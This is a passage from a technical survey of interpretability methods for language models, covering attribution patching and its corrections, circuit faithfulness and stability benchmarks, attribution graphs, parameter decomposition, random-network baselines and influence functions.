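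Integrated gradients can replace the single slope with the average slope over the change. As $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the slope of $a^2$ averages 4, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the true effect of 8. Doing this for each component separately is accurate but slow. With ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 backward passes per prompt. At that rate, each task that Zhang and Wang studied would take about 25 days on one graphics processor.

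The integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching moves all components from their clean to their corrupted values together, so ten points take ten passes, however many edges there are. But it estimates a different quantity from the effect of a single patch. Suppose the metric is $ab$ and both activations go from 1 to 3. Patching $a$ alone raises the metric from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. On the joint path, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 2, and multiplying it by the change in $a$, also 2, gives $a$ a score of 4. The two joint scores add up to 8, the effect of patching both, while the two separate effects add up to 4. The joint version therefore seems better for choosing a set of edges to patch together, and worse for predicting the effects of single patches.

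### Saturation, cancellation and redistribution

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation, which is common in attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its attention score, almost flat at both ends. A score of 10 relative to the other tokens gives a weight of 0.99995. If a patch lowers the score to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. The slope at 10 is 0.000045, so the gradient-based estimate is a fall of 0.00045, about a thousandth of the true one.

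The second is cancellation, which can happen when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the linear approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Edin and colleagues identified a third problem, softmax redistribution. The attention weights $A_j$ of a head must add up to 1, so lowering the score of one token shifts its weight to the others. If the head's output is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the value at token $j$, its derivative with respect to score $s_i$ is

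$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = A_i (v_i - o).$$

If a head divides its attention between two tokens with the same value, $v_i$ equals $o$ and both derivatives are zero. Changing one score does leave the output unchanged, because the other token's attention weight changes to compensate. But the zeros are misleading about the pair, since the two tokens together supply the entire output, like the two soldiers in the first section. Edin and colleagues therefore remove this compensation from the softmax's backward pass.

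Their correction works better for joint effects than for single patches. Zhang and Wang compared it with plain attribution patching on the heads with the largest single effects, and it increased the error in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task, the error rose from 18% to 55%.

### AtP\*

AtP\* (Kramár et al.) corrects for saturation and cancellation separately. To correct for saturation, it calculates the new attention weights exactly for queries and keys and applies the gradient only to the rest of the network. In the saturation example, it would use the attention weight's actual drop of 0.5. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

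AtP\* handles cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop. For each layer, GradDrop sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and recomputes the estimates. It then sums the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because dropping the component's own layer gives zero. In the cancellation example, suppose the indirect effect runs through one layer of a 12-layer network. Dropping that layer gives 10, and dropping any of the ten unrelated layers gives 0.1. The final score is $(10 + 10 \times 0.1)/11 = 1$. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results.

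Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They sorted components by estimated effect, patched them in that order, and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random groups of components. The correction for queries and keys caught many of the components that attribution patching had missed. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

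This test suits the way they recommend using the method. Patching quickly exposes a component whose score is too high, but a component whose score is wrongly close to zero would otherwise go unpatched. As a safeguard, they patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect they could have missed. Their results concern the ranking of components, so they don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

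### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the activation change $\delta$ but multiplies it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that simplify the nonlinear steps. Like most transformer versions of LRP, it treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which RelP also treats as a constant. Where a network multiplies two signals that depend on the same activation, RelP halves the gradient.

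The halving rule turns the slope of $a^2$ from $2a$ into $a$. If a patch moves the activation from 3 to 0, the score is −9, which equals the true change, while the gradient gives −18. If the patch moves it from 1 to 3, the score is 2 and the gradient gives 4, but the true change is 8. LRP's rules preserve totals measured from zero, so they don't guarantee accuracy for a patch between two nonzero values, and how well they work has to be tested empirically.

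Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. The table gives the correlations for four of them, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Component | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
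| Attention outputs | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |

The difference between the two methods was largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was useless and relevance patching was nearly as good as activation patching itself, while using no more compute than attribution patching. Attribution patching worked well for MLP outputs in Gemma2-2B, and it was slightly better than relevance patching for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, relevance patching was better throughout but only moderately accurate. These comparisons use correlation, which ignores scale, so scores that were all half the true size would get a perfect 1.

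### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang take the most direct approach and add the missing second-order term:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the term requires only the product $H\delta$. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ gives $H\delta$ directly. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimates took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

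If the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance along the patch, the remaining error is at most $L \lVert\delta\rVert^3 / 6$. When a large patch makes this error too large, as it still can, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, which divides the bound by $K^2$.

They argue that earlier repairs fall short because most of the error comes from the network downstream rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. To test this, they compared the curvature of the whole network, $d^2M/dz^2$, with the local curvature, $f''(z)$, at MLP neurons before the activation function $f$. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

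This comparison is less damaging to local corrections than it seems. With $h = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dh}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\, f'(z)^2.$$

A sensible local correction would multiply $f''(z)$ by the downstream slope $dM/dh$, which the backward pass already computes, but Zhang and Wang's version omits this slope. Their results also suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a great deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35% for neurons measured before the activation function and 4% for neurons measured after it. Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the function for this reason.

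Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

For $a^2$ going from 1 to 3, the score is $8/(2 \times 4) = 1$, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors. The paper suggests correcting only the flagged components to save time. But the score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so applying the correction after calculating the score takes almost no extra computation. The score could still help decide which components to estimate with several steps.

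Their main test covered models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were the indirect-object prompts ("names"), factual completions ("facts"), and sentences in which a war must end in a later year than it began ("years"). The table gives the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
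|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
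| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

On names, five steps removed 82% of the error in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, but five steps brought it below the original level. On facts, five steps removed only 6 to 23% of the error, depending on the model, leaving errors of 32 to 64%.

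Curvature alone probably doesn't explain these leftover errors. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the true effect as points are added, and so should the correction as steps are added. On facts, the two methods agree closely but are both far from the measured effect. On names in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Perhaps the metric changes too abruptly for these step sizes, or the effect the methods integrate differs from the one that was measured.

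Correcting the estimates for single patches exactly requires a separate product $H\delta$ for each component, and there can be thousands of components. Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes one product for all components together and reads off each one's part, but this product includes the interactions between components. For example, if the metric is $ab$ and both activations go from 1 to 3, patching $a$ alone changes the metric by 2, which the first-order estimate already gets right. The joint product adds another 2, giving 4, the same as the joint version of integrated gradients.

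Even so, the correction can help when the gradient underestimates a component's effect. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 marked the head as suspect.

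### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign for many components. To correct the estimates, they patch a small sample of components and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the unpatched components. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

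On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The gains on single prompts extended to a model with 32 billion parameters. Errors also recur across prompts, so a separate correction for each component can be learned from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual completion, these corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79%. The Hessian-vector correction did worst on this kind of task, although the two studies used different models and measures. The learned correction needs representative prompts from the same task, and measuring them is worthwhile only in large analyses, in some cases of a few thousand prompts or more.

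## Circuits built from gradient scores

To explain a behavior, researchers usually go beyond ranking components and pick out a circuit, the subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out the behavior. They average the scores over many prompts and keep the components or connections that score above a threshold. They then run the network with everything else ablated, usually by giving the excluded parts their activations from the corrupted prompt. If the network still behaves as before, they call the circuit faithful.

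### Measuring faithfulness

Let $m(N)$ be the logit difference of the full network, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $m(\emptyset)$ its value when everything is ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the gap that the circuit recovers:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

If the full network scores 4, the fully ablated network −4 and the circuit 2, then $f = 6/8 = 0.75$. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some of the excluded components may have been pushing the full network away from the right answer.

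A large enough circuit is always faithful, since the whole network has $f = 1$. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. They summarize the results in two numbers, where $k$ is the share of edges kept:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

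The performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero if the circuits behave just like the full model, so it suits someone who wants to explain the model's behavior, correct or not.

The benchmark uses the John and Mary prompts, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions. It runs them on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. A fifth model was trained to implement a known circuit, so there the benchmark can measure how often a true edge outranks a false one, with 0.5 as chance. The table gives that figure and the circuit-model distance for four combinations of model and task:

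| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Colors, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Easy science, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
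| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across both measures. Whole components did badly partly because including a component is counted as including all its outgoing edges.

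Exact patching, which gradient methods are supposed to approximate, gave surprisingly uneven results. It was excellent on GPT-2 Small but poor on Qwen, and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, whereas a circuit test ablates thousands of edges together. So a method can predict single patches perfectly and still produce a bad circuit. Accounting for joint effects doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the learned mask does this and did not perform best.

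The ranking also depends on how the test ablates the excluded edges. Scores computed with corrupted-prompt activations beat scores computed with average activations, as one would expect when the test also uses corrupted-prompt activations.

Some later gains came from combining scores or filtering out unreliable ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged three gradient scores with a learned mask and reached a performance ratio of 2.43 for names in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose sign kept changing, and changed how it selected from the remaining edges. This worked very well on most tasks, but on color questions in Llama-3.1-8B the distance was 0.45, compared with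 0.14 for integrated gradients over inputs.

### How much the circuit depends on the analysis

Faithfulness doesn't show that another researcher would find the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it varies. They first measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small by exact patching, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean. The true effects therefore vary between prompts, and the gradient estimate adds more variation.

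Averaging removes much of this. If an edge's standard deviation equals its mean, an average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of only about 3%. But a threshold can turn small differences between edges with similar scores into different circuits. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled data sets for each task and rebuilt the circuit each time, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

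| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Share of inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Changes to the method mattered more. On the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients found 28 edges and another found 10. The two versions differed in how they averaged the scores and what they patched in. The overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, yet each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs.

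That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to present *the* circuit for a task. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On the names task, the circuits for this model had 3 to 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of inputs. They had not captured the behavior, so their instability is little evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. Méloux and colleagues also note that their index weights all edges equally, so it could hide a stable core of edges if the others vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

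The choice of corrupted prompt changes the circuit too. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the edges they found depended on the strength of the noise. Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Patching* proposes a method that needs no corrupted prompt. The method matched or beat edge attribution patching on twelve tasks in two small models.

Some variation between circuits comes from the model itself. Sun compared rankings of edge scores in Gemma-2-2B across 64 kinds of addition problem, which differed in the number of digits in each operand. Problems with a longer first number formed a separate group from problems with a longer second number, a difference that a single averaged circuit would have hidden. The model's accuracy also differed between them, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

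### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit could still be uninformative about how the model does a particular task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose two more requirements. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components matter on each example of the task. It is specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would.

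They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by score. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. "Reuse" is the share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The "specificity gap" is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five:

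| Units scored | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers are consistent but barely specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but inconsistent. The circuits of heads and layers overlap because every task needs many of the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token.

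For most tasks, ablating the circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number and types of components. That comparison alone would correctly show that an addition circuit was important for addition, but would miss that it was about as important for science questions. However, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

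The neuron result is harder to interpret. The model may use different neurons for different additions, or noise in the per-example scores may change their ranking. Either way, the few neurons that recur matter a great deal on most tasks. Researchers hope learned features will be better units than neurons, but in a test on Gemma-2-2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

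The two scoring methods also produced different circuits. For the same task, their circuits of heads and layers had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found with integrated gradients for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

At a coarser level, neuron scores do identify stable structure. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks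 in other domains. The ablations are stronger evidence than the overlap because they don't depend on the gradient estimate being accurate.

### Attribution graphs

If neither layers nor neurons are good units, one option is to learn new ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic learned units and chose them so that gradients would exactly measure the direct effects between them.

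They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the MLP layers using features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

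Training penalizes both the error in $\hat{y}$ and the number of active features. Many of the features have a recognizable meaning, such as Texas or "say a capital".

To analyze one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms that make up the difference from the true MLP outputs. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalization at their values on that prompt. With these nonlinearities gone, the input to each feature is a linear function of the earlier features, and gradient times activation gives each feature's direct effect without any approximation:

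$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to the activation of an earlier node $s$, with the nonlinearities held fixed. If two features with activations 2 and 1 have weights 1.5 and −0.5, and an error term adds 0.4, then $h_t = 3 - 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9$. The contributions always sum to $h_t$, so the saturation and interaction that cause errors in attribution patching cannot arise in these direct effects.

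The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are words, features, error terms and outputs. It can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behavior.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", alongside a more direct path. An intervention on the real model gave much better evidence than the graph alone. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

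#### What the graphs leave out

Freezing parts of the computation makes the graph exact but leaves those parts unexplained. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but not that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". Likewise, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but not to any knowledge about 1945. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

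Error terms are another gap, because they feed into other nodes but nothing in the graph explains them. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a behavior can depend on a feature being suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognizes a name.

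Even a complete graph would describe the replacement model, which may reach the same output as the original model by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by perturbing features in an 18-layer test model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the test model. One layer after a perturbation, the effects were similar in both models, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Without error terms or frozen attention, the replacement gave the same next word as the test model on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

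Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among the successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. A method that works a quarter of the time is useful for generating hypotheses, but an auditor could not rely on it to rule anything out.

Later work has improved the transcoders. A common measure is the replacement score, roughly the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to input words rather than to error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) raised it from 0.577 to 0.617 by letting the number of active features vary between layers but keeping the total per token the same. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though the models and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

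*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) objects that this score measures how well the transcoder reconstructs the MLP outputs. It argues that a replacement model should explain behavior on its own and respond to perturbations as the original does. It therefore compares the outputs of the full replacement model with those of the full original. This is the better test, because the error terms otherwise guarantee the right output on the prompt under study.

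### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights, whereas a transcoder adds new parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which writes the network's parameters as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network and may span several layers. The aim is for the network to need only a few components to process each input.

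To decide which components an input needs, the method scores each one by

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x) \cdot P_c\big)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. This is a first-order estimate of how much the outputs would change if $P_c$ were missing. The method keeps the top-scoring components, runs the network with only those, and adjusts all the components so that the output stays the same. It also pushes each component to be simple, in the sense of having low rank. On toy networks whose mechanisms were known in advance, it recovered them.

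This estimate can be wrong, however, because removing a whole component is not a small change. For example, if a two-layer network computes $f = w_1 w_2 x$ and one component contains both weights, the component's score is twice the true effect of removing it, for the same reason that the gradient scores for $x_1 x_2$ added up to twice the output.

The same group dropped gradient scores within months. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give several reasons. The original method was expensive and sensitive to its settings, including the number of components to keep. They also considered gradient attributions an often poor guide to causal importance. Their replacement divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains small networks to predict an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. It then multiplies the piece by

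$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, and one with importance 0 may be scaled down by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original under these random removals while pushing the importances down. A piece can therefore get a low score only if the network does not need it when other pieces are being removed too.

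The new method was more robust and found the known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model and found pieces of GPT-2 Small related to concepts such as golf. Both models are small. Each piece also belongs to a single layer, so someone has to group the pieces afterwards to describe a mechanism that spans several layers. The change is still significant because the researchers could have refined their gradient scores but chose to learn from actual removals instead.

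### Tests on random networks

Ranking always produces a top 10%, whether or not the network has learned anything. One control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, as researchers did earlier with saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which learn features from a network's activations much as transcoders do. In many settings, features from random transformers had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of features from trained ones. The inputs already have structure, and a random network preserves some of it, so a feature can respond to one particular word even when the network is untrained.

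Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem extends to feature attribution and even causal analyses. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. They recommend testing explanations against a null hypothesis based on a random network.

One reply is that these findings may still be true, because a random network also computes something, and exact patching correctly measures which of its components affect the output. It would be a mistake, however, to infer that training had built a mechanism for the task. Heap and colleagues conclude that common quality scores are insufficient, and call for routine random baselines and measures of how abstract the features are.

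Circuit studies have some protection, because they usually start from a task that the model can do. Arad and colleagues note that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, which a random network would not reach. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control because it performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is trained and much smaller, so the control can't show how much of the structure would appear in a large network with random weights.

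## Influence functions and the training data

A circuit can describe how a trained network produces an output, but not which training examples made it work that way. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, retrain the network and measure how the output changes, which is called the leave-one-out effect. This takes one training run per example, and a language model may be trained on hundreds of millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect from gradients at the end of a single run.

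Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how much a few unusual observations can distort a result. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small data sets; one study from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

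### How the minimum moves

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) \big].$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, because $z$ had a weight of $1/n$ in the average. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

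$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the distance the minimum has moved. Over a short distance, a gradient changes by about its Hessian times $\Delta$. Since $\nabla R$ was zero at the old minimum, this gives

$$\epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \big[ H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \big] \Delta \approx 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. The term $\epsilon \nabla^2 L \, \Delta$ multiplies two small quantities. Dropping it leaves $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. An output $f$ then changes by about its own gradient times $\Delta$, so the influence of $z$ on $f$, per unit of extra weight, is

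$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The factor $\nabla L$ is the example's pull on the parameters. It is largest for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian turns this pull into a movement of the parameters. The movement is small in directions where the loss curves steeply, because a larger one would raise the loss on the other examples too much, and it is much larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Finally, $\nabla f$ turns this movement into a change in the output.

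Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian when computing influence for a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognize a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and the images overlap. In fact, many 7s were harmful. The model treated them as so different from the test image that training on them made it less likely to classify that image as a 7.

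### A worked example

For example, a model might predict the same number, its only parameter $\theta$, for each of the data points 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 4. The loss on each example has a curvature of 1, so $H = 1$. The gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so its influence on $\theta$ is 6. Removing it means $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the estimated change in the prediction is −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

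The gap comes from the dropped term. The example 10 supplied a quarter of the curvature that limits how far the prediction moves. Removing it leaves a curvature of 0.75, and $-1.5 / 0.75$ is exactly −2.

For a mean of $n$ examples, the estimated effect of removing one example is always $1 - 1/n$ times the true effect. With 1,000 examples the error is 0.1%, but it grows with the share of the data removed. When half the data is removed, the summed estimates give half the true change. Koh and Liang leave such large changes, for example removing all the patients from one hospital, as an open question.

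Estimates for single examples can already be useful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to the hospital. They had removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was hard to identify from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature for being a child. But for one misjudged child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

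### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, that training reached a true minimum, and that the loss curves upward in every direction there, so the minimum is unique and $H$ has an inverse.

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. In the mean example, if the model predicts $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ instead of $\theta$, every pair that adds up to 4 minimizes the loss. The loss is flat along this line of pairs, so $H$ has no inverse, and there is no unique change in the parameters when the 10 is removed.

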